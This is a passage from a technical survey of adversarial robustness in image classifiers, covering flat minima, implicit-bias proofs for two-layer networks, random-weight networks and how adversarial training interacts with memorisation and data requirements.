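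Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, give a more general version. They use the singular values of the network's derivatives, which measure how strongly its outputs respond to changes in different directions. For every training input x and every change to it of length at most γ, they find a weight change with the same effect on the output and a length of at most

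$$\max_x\frac{\sigma^{x}_{\max}}{\sigma^{\theta}_{\min}}\;\gamma$$

where σˣ_max is the greatest sensitivity to the input and σᶿ_min the smallest sensitivity to the weights. If σᶿ_min is close to zero, the network would have to be flat over an enormous region for this to guarantee anything.

### One weight change for all images

The weight change Δ in the first-layer calculation contains x, so each image needs a different one. Flatness usually concerns a single weight change and its effect on the average loss over all images. Sharpness-aware minimisation, the best-known method for finding flat minima, has the objective

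$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,L(\theta+\Delta,x,y)\,]$$

It searches for the weight change that most increases the average loss. Adversarial training takes the maximum before averaging, so each image gets the perturbation that most increases its own loss.

With 50,000 training images, a weight change that raises the average loss by only 0.0001 could raise the loss on a single image by 5, enough to push the probability of its correct label below 1%. A different weight change could do the same to another image, so a minimum could in principle be this flat and still be fragile at every training image.

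The gap disappears if the average loss is exactly zero throughout the region, because no single image can then have a positive loss. Yoo and Yoon make this kind of assumption to show that training on nearby variants of each image leads to flatter minima. But cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is never exactly zero with finite weights. The matching weight changes also apply to images in the dataset used to measure flatness, so flatness on the training set does not directly measure vulnerability to attacks on new images.

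### Changing the flatness without changing the network

The one-neuron network shows why flatness is hard to measure. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give N(x) = max(x, 0), so the two networks respond identically to every input and are equally robust to attack. But rescaling the layers from the first pair of weights to the second raises the total curvature of the loss, 2(w² + v²), from 4 to about 200, which makes the minimum about fifty times sharper.

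In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled the weights of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its largest curvature was 1,990 before rescaling, 505 after they scaled the weights up, and 7,936 after they scaled them down, while its robustness stayed the same. Among the networks they compared, this curvature was not correlated with adversarial robustness. They therefore measure each weight change relative to the length of the weights in its layer, which cancels the effect of rescaling.

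Another difficulty remains even then, because a classifier can become flatter just by becoming more confident. Consider a classifier with one input, x, that gives class 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−βx)) and therefore answers class 1 whenever x is positive. One measure of flatness that takes the size of the weights into account is relative flatness, which in this case equals

$$\beta^2x^2\,p(1-p)$$

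with smaller values meaning a flatter loss. At x = 1, it is about 0.42 for β = 2 and about 0.0000008 for β = 20. The second classifier is half a million times flatter by this measure, but an attacker has to move the input by the same distance, 1, to change either classifier's answer.

The formula also doesn't depend on the true label. If an attacker moves a class 0 input far enough past the boundary, the classifier becomes confidently wrong, and the loss there looks just as flat as it does at a confidently correct input. Flatness at a point describes only the area very close to it, so it can't rule out errors further away but still within the perturbation budget.

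### Turning flatness into a guarantee

*When flatness does (not) guarantee adversarial robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) uses an upper bound on relative flatness to calculate how far an input can move before its loss rises by more than a chosen amount. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) identifies an error in the step that applies this bound to a whole training set.

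For a small input change of length ρ, the loss rises by roughly its slope times ρ plus half its curvature times ρ². The guarantee includes only the curvature term, on the assumption that the slope is zero at a minimum. But a minimum of the average loss only requires the average slope with respect to the weights to be zero, so individual examples can still have steep slopes that cancel each other.

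Opazo's counterexample has three training examples with the same input, 1. Two have label 1 and the third has label 0. The best a classifier can do is give label 1 a probability of 2/3. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 then raises the loss for label 1 by about 0.0023, while the formula allows an increase of only 0.000011, which is more than 210 times too small. The counterexample depends on the conflicting labels, which prevent the classifier from fitting all three examples. If a network fits every training label with high confidence, the slopes at individual training examples are also close to zero, so the error matters less on those examples than on new images.

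The slope term, which the curvature calculation omits, does matter on new images. Opazo tested five CIFAR-10 ResNets on 2,048 test images by perturbing the activations just before the last layer. When the活activations changed by 0.1% of their length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every case, and the slope term was typically about ten times as large as the curvature term. When the permitted increase in loss was 0.1, the distance calculated from curvature alone was too large for 24% of the network-image pairs. These tests changed internal activations, not pixels, so they don't measure how often an attack on the image would succeed.

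The flatness bound can also differ between sets of weights that define the same classifier. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class shifts all the class scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it can make the bound arbitrarily large. Setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention, doubles the bound on average compared with centring the weights around zero.

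Opazo repairs the guarantee by putting the slope back. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the last-layer activations and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, a change d to the activations raises the loss by at most

$$\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2$$

This bound holds for changes of any size, and adding a common vector to the weights doesn't affect it. To turn it into a guarantee about pixels, we also need to know how much a change in the image can alter the activations. Flatness in the last layer doesn't measure this sensitivity, which comes from the earlier layers and may be what an attacker exploits.

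### Flatness under attack

The evidence for flatness is better when researchers measure it on attacked images. Stutz and colleagues use the robust loss, which is the loss after a PGD attack. They perturb the weights, attack the images again, and record how much the robust loss rises. Their worst-case measure is

$$\max_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w+\nu,x+\delta,y)\Big]-\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w,x+\delta,y)$$

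averaged over test images, where w is the network's weights and ν is a weight change limited to a fixed share of each layer's length. Their average-case measure uses random weight changes instead of the most harmful one.

The two measures need very different scales. Random changes could be as large as half of each layer's length, whereas changes chosen to do harm raised the loss quickly at 0.5% of that length. As with image noise, a change spread over many directions does much less damage than one aimed in the worst direction.

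Across many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, networks with flatter robust loss tended to have lower robust loss on test images. The relationship was stronger when flatness was measured with random weight changes than with changes chosen to increase the loss. Flatness also decreased during robust overfitting, the rise in adversarial test error late in training. Some methods designed to find flatter minima also improved robustness. This is stronger evidence that flatness helps than the correlation alone, but such methods can also change other properties of a network.

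One of these methods, adversarial weight perturbation, attacks the weights as well as the images during training:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(w+\nu,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Stutz and colleagues report that training a network against harmful changes to its weights improves robustness on new images. In plots, the robust loss then looked flatter along random weight directions but particularly sharp along harmful ones, the kind used in training. Other changes, such as using smaller batches, improved robustness without making the minimum look flatter. Stutz and colleagues prefer numerical measures because plots are unreliable, but these cases make it harder to attribute the improvements to flatness itself.

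Robust loss also differs from adversarial error, because a network can lower its loss by being less confident in its wrong answers while still giving them. Label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less certain of every label, reduced the late rise in robust loss without a similar reduction in adversarial error.

These results are for adversarially trained networks, and Stutz and colleagues say we shouldn't expect flatness of the ordinary loss to track robustness. The ordinary network that Huang and colleagues trained on SVHN was at a flat minimum and generalised well, but the flatness was in the loss on unattacked images. Flatness of the robust loss may help explain why some adversarially trained networks withstand attacks on new images better than others, but it doesn't show that sharp minima make ordinary networks fragile.

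## Vulnerability with clean labels, fresh data or no training

If memorising is a necessary cause of adversarial vulnerability, a network with nothing to memorise should be robust. We can test this by removing the wrong labels first, then the fixed training set, and finally the training itself.

### A robust solution that training misses

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove that training can lead a two-layer ReLU network to a fragile solution even though a robust network of the same kind fits the same data. No label has to be wrong. The network is

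$$N(x)=\sum_j v_j\max(w_j\cdot x+b_j,\,0)$$

and the sign of N(x) gives the class. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss.

Neither loss ever reaches zero. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the loss further, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. The direction is also all that matters for classification, because scaling up all the weights and biases together never changes the sign of an output. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that the direction approaches a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem,

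$$\min_\theta\;\tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_iN_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

where θ contains all the weights and biases. The problem asks for the smallest θ that gives every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, but it need not be the best one.

For a linear classifier w · x, the smallest weights also give the greatest robustness. An input with an output of 1 lies 1/‖w‖ from the decision boundary, so a shorter w puts the boundary farther away. An example from Vardi and colleagues shows that this relation does not hold in a network with a hidden layer.

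Suppose we have 10,000 training inputs in d = 10,000 dimensions, all perpendicular to each other and 100 units long, with half the labels 1 and half −1. We can fit them with a network that has one hidden neuron for each example. Neuron j has a bias of −1 and weights 2xⱼ/d, which point in the direction of its example, xⱼ. It outputs 1 at its own example. At every other example its input is −1, so it stays off. An attacker has to move an example by at least 50 units to switch its neuron off or any other neuron on.

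If the weights are now halved to xⱼ/d and the biases removed, each neuron still outputs 1 at its own example, but its input at every other example is exactly zero, so even a tiny increase switches it on. The attacker can add a little of each of the 5,000 examples with the opposite label, which raises the output of each of their neurons by 0.0004. Together these neurons contribute 2 towards the wrong class, which flips the network's answer. The total change to the input is only 2.8 units long.

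The maximum-margin problem favours the fragile network. If we balance the weights between the two layers, which leaves the outputs unchanged, the sum of squared weights and biases is about 20,000 for the robust network and 200 for the fragile one. Nearly all the difference comes from the biases that keep the robust network's neurons from responding to each other's examples.

### The general proof

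The first-order conditions say that at any stationary point, each neuron's weights are a combination of training inputs:

$$w_j=v_j\sum_i\lambda_i\,y_i\,\sigma'_{ij}\,x_i$$

Here λᵢ is zero or positive, and σ′ᵢⱼ is the slope of neuron j at example i, between 0 and 1. This suggests an attack along the sum of all the training inputs, each multiplied by its label:

$$z=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i$$

where η sets the length. Suppose the attacker subtracts z from an example with label 1. Because the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, this cannot raise the input of any neuron that votes for class 1, and it pushes up the inputs of the neurons that vote for class −1. Some of those neurons may start below zero, where pushing has no effect on the output. The first part of the move therefore brings them all up to zero, and the rest raises their total output by at least 2. Vardi and colleagues also show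 that every training example has an output of exactly 1 or −1 at the stationary point, so a shift of 2 is enough to reverse the answer.

The theorem assumes that all inputs have length √d and that each class makes up at least a share c of the data. If p is the largest inner product between two different inputs, ignoring its sign, the number of examples m can be at most

$$m\le\frac{d+1}{3(p+1)}$$

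The attack then succeeds with a perturbation of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). If the inputs are perpendicular and m is proportional to d, this length stays constant as the dimension grows, while a robust network could withstand perturbations of length proportional to √d. For random points on the sphere, m can be about √d/log d, and the attack length grows roughly like d^(1/4).

In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the limit on m allows only about eight random points. Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments with far more data than the theorem permits, up to d^1.5 examples in 100 to 1,000 dimensions. At least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest output, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

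However, those experiments used random labels, so the networks could only have memorised them. The theorem doesn't rule out memorising either. Nearly perpendicular examples provide little information about each other's labels, so even correctly labelled ones could have high memorisation scores. The theorem shows that networks can be vulnerable without wrong labels, but a network that generalises would be a better test of whether vulnerability comes from memorising.

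The robust network has a separate neuron for each training example, and that neuron stays off everywhere else, which makes the network very close to a lookup table. In this setting, the network that memorises the data more literally is therefore the more robust one.

### A network that generalises and is still fragile

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) provide the better test in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all the examples in a cluster have the same correct label. Given at least k(ln d)² training examples and a high enough dimension, they prove that a network at any stationary point of the maximum-margin problem has a low test error, however wide it is, but is vulnerable on nearly every input to a change of length at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now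 the smaller class's share of the clusters. Yet some two-layer network classifies the data correctly and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

Suppose there are 1,600 clusters in a million dimensions, with exactly perpendicular centres and a radius of about 1. This satisfies the assumptions about the clusters, and the theorem requires about 305,000 training examples, or 190 per cluster. If we leave one out, the other 189 in its cluster still show what its label should be, so the average memorisation score is close to zero. The network is therefore fragile even though it has fitted no wrong labels and hardly depends on any single example.

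A linear classifier gives a rough idea of how fragile the trained ReLU networks are. If its weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d, its output at each centre is 1 or −1. The weight vector has length √(k/d), or 0.04, so the boundary is 25 units from every centre. The centres are about 1,400 units apart, and the nearest-neighbour rule would withstand changes of about 700. Frei and colleagues show that the networks, like this classifier, are sensitive to all k cluster directions at once. Their theorem doesn't specify the constant, so 25 units is only a guide.

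One perturbation, added or subtracted according to the class, fools the network on nearly every input. Its direction is a weighted sum of the cluster centres, so it depends on the data distribution rather than on the particular training sample or starting weights. Two networks trained on separate samples would therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbation, which memorising individual examples could not easily explain.

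This result is a counterexample to the claim that memorising is necessary for vulnerability, at least for two of the three meanings of "memorising". The third meaning also fits poorly, because the cluster centres belong to the distribution and aren't quirks of one dataset. But the proof covers only two-layer networks at the end point of unlimited training.

### Changing what the neurons learn

The same data can produce a robust network if the neurons respond differently to their inputs. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study K perpendicular clusters whose centres have length 1. They argue that ordinary ReLU neurons learn the average direction of each class, while neurons with a modified response learn the individual cluster centres. The modified neuron outputs

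$$\frac{\max(w\cdot x,\,0)^p}{\|w\|^{p-1}}$$

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU. A larger p sharply reduces the response to inputs that point in a different direction from the neuron's weights.

With 100 clusters, half in each class, an attacker can shift an input 0.01 towards each of the 50 opposing centres and 0.01 away from each centre of its own class, moving it a total distance of 0.1. In the classifier built from class averages, these shifts add up and reduce the output from 1 to 0. If each cluster has its own neuron and p is 3, the 50 opposing neurons contribute only 0.01³ each, or 0.00005 in total, and the output stays at about 0.97. Min and Vidal prove that, with K clusters and a high enough dimension, the class-average classifier fails at a distance of about 1/√K, while the classifier with one neuron per cluster withstands changes of up to about 0.71, however many clusters there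 are.

Those theorems apply to classifiers that Min and Vidal constructed by hand. They conjecture that training from small random weights finds these classifiers, and support this with a partial analysis and experiments. They also report that shallow networks with the modified neurons were much more robust than ReLU networks on real datasets. If the conjecture is right, the vulnerability depends on how the architecture and training method summarise a class, even when the labels are perfect.

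Training may also be too slow to reach a robust solution. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a two-neuron ReLU network with one training example at −1 and another at 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and both gradient flow and ordinary gradient descent eventually approach it. The position of the boundary after t steps is

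$$x^*(t)=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting weights, while the denominator grows only like ln t. If the boundary is 0.1 from its best position after 1,000 steps, it will be about 0.05 away after a million steps and 0.025 away after a trillion. Convergence is this slow from almost every starting point.

This slowness also limits how far the other proofs apply to ordinary networks, because training usually stops long before the direction of the weights settles. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues kept raising the learning rate and trained until the loss was below 10^(−30).

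### Boundaries that are too simple

The clustered data suggest that a network can be fragile because it has learned too little about the structure inside each class. *How benign is benign overfitting?* makes this argument using an example with no label noise. Sanyal and colleagues place small discs of data around points with whole-number coordinates (a, b) and assign each disc to a class according to whether a + b is even or odd. If only the points (a, a) and (a, a + 1) carry data, the two classes form parallel diagonal rows that a straight line separates perfectly.

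The line midway between the rows is only 0.35 from each centre. The parity rule finds the nearest whole-number point and checks whether its coordinates add up to an even number, so its regions are the squares of a chessboard, with each centre 0.5 from the nearest edge. If the discs are very small, an attacker who can move inputs by 0.4 can fool the straight line everywhere but never the parity rule.

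Sanyal and colleagues prove a more general but weaker statement. For some budgets, every line that fits the data has an adversarial error of at least 0.05%, while the parity rule has none. They also point out that parity rules are slightly simpler than straight lines by VC dimension, even though the chessboard looks more complicated. VC dimension is a standard measure of how many points a family of rules can label in every possible way. So a preference for simple boundaries depends on how the learner represents its inputs.

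If coarse labels let a network ignore the structure inside a class, finer labels should make it more robust. Sanyal and colleagues first tested this on the diagonal rows by giving every disc its own label, training a network to tell the discs apart, and merging its predictions into the original two classes. The resulting classifier had a more intricate boundary and wider margins than a network trained directly on the two classes. An adversarially trained network exceeded both on each measure.

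They then ran the same test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the 20 broad labels and another on the 100 fine labels. They added up the second network's scores within each group so that both networks predicted the broad labels. The network trained on fine labels had the lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget they tried.

Both networks were trained on the same pictures and could have memorised them equally well. Memorising doesn't obviously explain why training a network to make more distinctions should make it more robust. However, fine labels also carry more information, and a network that is more accurate on ordinary images will usually have a lower adversarial error too. Merging the scores may also change how easily PGD finds an attack. The experiment supports the idea that networks learn too little about the structure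 inside a class, but it doesn't isolate that cause.

### New training points at every step

A network trained on clean labels could still memorise a fixed training set. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this by drawing new points at each training step. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, a point lay on. The ReLU network had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and trained for a million steps, with 50 new points per step, so it saw 50 million different points.

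Every batch was therefore as new to the network as a test set. The network made no errors on 20 million further random points, which puts its error rate below about 1.5 in 10 million with 95% confidence. Gilmer and colleagues then attacked it with PGD, returning each altered point to its own sphere after every step, so its true class never changed and it could have appeared in the data.

The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error it found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart. The network had no wrong labels and no repeated examples, and it was almost perfectly accurate, so this is the clearest case of vulnerability without memorising. The errors were also on the data manifold, so improbable inputs can't explain them.

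Gilmer and colleagues explain the result with a theorem similar to the one about Gaussian noise. If a model has an error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where n is the number of dimensions. At an error rate of one in 10 million, this limit is about 0.23 in 500 dimensions. For the average distance to reach 0.36, twice what the attack found, the error rate would have to fall below one in 10^15.

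They compared this limit with three architectures, trained either on new points at every step or on fixed sets of 1,000 to 100,000 points. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the limit. A network trained repeatedly on a small set made more errors, but the nearest one was still about as far away as the network's error rate allowed. On this task, memorising a small dataset seems to affect vulnerability only by raising ordinary test error.

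### When more data removes the errors

Another experiment on the spheres gives the memorising explanation some support. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs, which suits the task much better than ReLU neurons. After a rotation of the input, its decision boundary is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2=1$$

The network is perfect if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. A network trained on new points at every step had all 500 coefficients in this range and no adversarial examples. A network trained on a fixed set of a million points had 325 coefficients outside the range. It made no errors on 20 million random points, but it had adversarial examples.

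Many coefficients can be wrong without affecting accuracy. For example, if half of them are 1.2 and half are 0.4, every one is outside the permitted range, but their average is 0.8. A random point on the inner sphere is spread almost evenly over the 500 directions, so the sum is close to 0.8 and the network correctly classifies the point as "inner", with an error rate of only about one in 10^17. An attacker can change the classification by rotating the point about 0.26 towards the directions with a coefficient of 1.2, which raises the sum to the threshold of 1.

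The fixed training set evidently contributed to the vulnerability here, because replacing it with new points removed the adversarial examples. But the network wasn't memorising in the sense of storing individual labels. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its error rate at about 10^(−20), so leaving out one training point could hardly change its answer to that point. More data can make a model robust simply by determining its coefficients more precisely.

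Training can also make a perfect network vulnerable. When Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network with every coefficient in the correct range, further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss. Adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps of 50 points each, or only about 50,000 points. The usual loss rewards confidence on typical points, even when this worsens results on rare ones.

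The theorem about spheres does not carry over directly to images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of inputs that covers 1% of the data but lies 6.59 away from a typical image. An ordinary convolutional network with a test error of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away on average. So low test error doesn't force errors to be as close as 1.3 on MNIST, and something about the trained network must explain why they are.

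### Networks with random weights

A network can be sensitive to small changes before it has seen any data. *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) studies networks with random Gaussian weights, as they are before training. A linear model shows the main idea. Suppose the output is b · x, where b is a random vector and x has length √d. A random b is typically almost orthogonal to x, so the output is only about as large as ‖b‖. Moving x by one unit along b changes the output by ‖b‖, so a step of about one unit is enough to reverse the output's sign.

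This step is only 1/√d as long as the input, or less than 2% of its length when the input has 3,072 dimensions. The argument depends only on the mismatch between a random direction and the input and involves no training examples.

The hard part is showing that a random network is close enough to linear for this to work. Daniely and Shacham proved it in 2020 for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues then proved it for two-layer networks that could be much wider, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to more layers. Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width and covered many other activation functions. They only needed the network to be nearly linear along the gradient that the attack follows, not in every direction.

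Image classifiers usually have convolutional layers, whose weights are not independent because the same weights are applied at many positions. In experiments with untrained convolutional networks, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that the relative distance to the nearest adversarial example shrank like 1/√d. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist when a random convolutional layer feeds into any layered network, but the distance it guarantees isn't the shortest possible.

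Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step of constant length reverses a random convolutional network's answer with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1. If most of the d input values are not close to zero, the step is a relative change of about 1/√d.

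Their proof has three parts. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient has a length of at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 anywhere within a distance of 2a/C. An attacker who follows the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

$$\frac{2a}{C}\times\frac{2C}{3}=\frac{4a}{3}$$

which is more than a, so the sign must flip. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limits how quickly they can widen, and requires a smooth activation function. This excludes ReLU itself, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar proof to work for it.

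### Does an untrained network count?

A random network's answer changes easily, but an adversarial example requires a model to get the true class wrong. A random network is right only by chance, so with two classes it is already wrong about half the time. Vardi and colleagues and Frei and colleagues both object that trained networks aren't random, so properties of random networks may not hold after training.

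The objection is sound, because training can align the weights with the data. In a million dimensions, with inputs 1,000 units long, the boundary of a random linear classifier is typically about one unit from an input. In the earlier example with 1,600 clusters, the boundary of the linear classifier built from the cluster centres was 25 units away. Learning the class averages made the model far more robust than random weights would, but much less robust than the nearest-neighbour rule, which could withstand changes of about 700 units.

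The direction of attack also differs. An attack on a random network depends on that network's weights, and the weights of two independently drawn networks have almost nothing in common in high dimensions, so random weights are a poor explanation for attacks that transfer. The perturbation that Frei and colleagues describe depends instead on the data and does transfer between networks.

Random starting weights are a more plausible explanation for attacks that fool only one network, such as those Nakkiran constructed, than for attacks that fool many. Melamed and colleagues showed that when the training data lie in a flat subspace, training leaves part of these weights unchanged, and an attacker can exploit that part. If something similar happens in image classifiers, some of their vulnerabilities could predate training.

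## What adversarial training does to memorisation

Removing everything a network could memorise doesn't make it robust. We can also make a network robust and check whether it memorises less. If vulnerability comes from memorising, an adversarially trained network should not fit the mislabelled or unusual pictures in its training set.

### Which labels a robust network leaves unfitted

In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. They then trained one network in the ordinary way and another adversarially, with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel. The ordinary network fitted every training label. The adversarially trained network did not fit 997 of the labels, 994 of which were random.

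The adversarially trained network missed only 3 of the roughly 51,000 images with untouched labels, so almost all its misses were images with random labels. But it still fitted most of the wrong labels. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 had random labels. About 900 of these would have received their true class by chance, leaving around 8,100 wrong labels, and the network fitted more than 7,000 of them. If it was nearly as robust as such networks usually are on MNIST, it had memorised thousands of wrong labels without losing much robustness.

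Sanyal and colleagues also found that adversarial training fitted none of the naturally mislabelled images they identified in MNIST and CIFAR-10, while ordinary training fitted them all. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they looked for mislabelled images among the training errors of their adversarially trained networks and so would have missed any wrong label those networks had fitted.

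On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-50 networks with increasing budgets, measured by straight-line distance, and tested them on unaltered images:

| Budget during training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.73 points |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.46 points |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.41 points |

Sanyal and colleagues link the falling accuracies to the network's failure to memorise. The last column doesn't fit that reading well, because the average memorisation score, which equals the expected generalisation gap, hardly changes. With a budget of 1, the network fails to fit about 7,000 of the 50,000 training images, compared with 10 for the ordinary network, yet its average score is about 0.044, close to the ordinary network's 0.047.

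A network that learned all the shared patterns the ordinary network learned, but memorised nothing, should classify its training images about as well as new ones, getting roughly 95% right. The network trained with a budget of 1 got 86% of its training images right. An ordinary network could probably have classified at least 4,600 of the 7,000 images it missed without training on them, so a lack of memorisation can't explain those misses. More likely, the network missed them because it didn't use non-robust features that would have helped.

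### What refusing rare examples costs

Some of the lost accuracy could still come from memorising less. Feldman's long-tail argument is that a learner that doesn't fit rare examples loses accuracy on similar cases later, and that these examples are hard to distinguish from mislabelled ones. A training method that avoids fitting exceptions will therefore fit neither a correctly labelled picture of an unusual cat nor a picture of a dog mislabelled as a cat. Ordinary training can fit both with little loss of accuracy, since few test images closely resemble the mislabelled dog.

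Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for this effect in real networks. For each pair of training and test examples, they estimated how much less likely a network is to get the test example right when the training example is missing. The networks had memorised outliers and mislabelled pictures, but also examples that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test pictures. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes an information-theoretic proof that learners need to memorise such single examples, but warns that the proof's assumptions may not describe typical datasets.

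Sanyal and colleagues used these influence estimates to find pairs of nearly identical images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that an ordinary network classified correctly and an adversarially trained one got wrong. They picked the pairs by hand, so the pairs show that the effect occurs but can't be used to estimate how often. In a more systematic comparison, the CIFAR-10 training images that only the adversarially trained network got wrong had higher memorisation scores than the average for their class.

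They also trained networks on points spread over circles of different sizes in a plane, with each circle belonging to one class. With ordinary training, the networks classified every circle correctly but left very small margins around many of them. With adversarial training, they misclassified some of the small circles, which held few points, but left wider margins around the large ones. In this experiment, at least, the networks became more robust on common examples by sacrificing accuracy on rare ones.

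### Rare images under attack

Adversarial training doesn't always prevent networks from fitting rare examples. In *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the networks fitted nearly all of them. Xu and colleagues called a CIFAR-100 training image atypical if its memorisation score was above 0.15, which was true of about 40% of the training set. They then picked out the test images whose classification depended strongly on one of these atypical images.

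After adversarial training, a large network classified almost every atypical training image correctly, even under attack. During training, its accuracy on the matching test images rose to about 40% without an attack but stayed at about 10% under attack. Memorising atypical images thus helped the network recognise similar ones, but didn't make it robust to attacks on them.

Atypical images also affected the rest. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet18 adversarially on the typical images alone, then on all the images together, and tested both versions on typical test images:

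| Training images | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Typical only | 92% | 52% |
| Typical and atypical | 85% | 44% |

They suggest that some atypical pictures resemble another class. If a network memorises a plate that looks like an apple, for instance, it may confuse other plates and apples too. As support, they report that the network's internal responses to different classes moved closer together as they added atypical images. However, the formula they print for "distance" actually measures similarity, so their figures, taken literally, would show the opposite.

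This result is unusual because the harm came from correctly labelled examples. But accuracy fell by 7 points without an attack and by 8 under attack, so most of the extra adversarial error could be ordinary error. The test images were also ones that atypical training images do not help with, so the test could not show any benefit from memorising them. In ordinary training, memorising atypical images did not change accuracy on typical ones.

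### How much data robustness needs

Xu and colleagues think robustness on rare images fails to generalise because one or two pictures of a kind are too few. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that such a data shortage can occur even in a very simple problem.

Each label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is drawn from a Gaussian centred on yθ*, where θ* is an unknown vector of length √d in d dimensions. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A learner can then reach at most 1% test error from a single example by using y times that example as the weights of a linear classifier.

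For an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε, with ε below 1/4 but not too small, averaging

$$n\;\ge\;c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

examples is enough to bring the adversarial error down to 1%. No learning method can do much better. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4) and there are fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, ignoring constants, every method has an expected adversarial error of almost one half or more. At a fixed budget, the data needed for robustness therefore grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

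An example shows where the requirement comes from. Let d be 10,000, let every coordinate of θ* be 1 or −1, and let σ be 6. A classifier built from one example has weights equal to θ* plus that example's noise. Its score on a new input from class 1 averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so it gets only 0.3% of inputs wrong. Now suppose an attacker can move every coordinate by 0.25 against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by about 12,100, because the weights are large, mostly from the stored noise, and raises the error to about 72%.

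Averaging five examples cancels much of the noise. The same attack now lowers the score by only about 5,700, and the remaining variation is also smaller, so the adversarial error falls to about 0.6%. The attack would lower the score of a classifier that used θ* itself by only 2,500. In general, averaging n examples leaves noise of σ/√n in each weight, and the attack stays weak as long as εσ/√n is small. Since σ grows like d^(1/4), n must grow like ε²√d.

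All the labels here are correct, and the classifier has no spare capacity to store exceptions. It is still fragile because its weights contain noise specific to its training examples, and more data removes that noise. This supports the memorising explanation in its loosest sense, that a model relies on quirks of its dataset.

The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each attacked coordinate back to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and one example is then enough. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the data they needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

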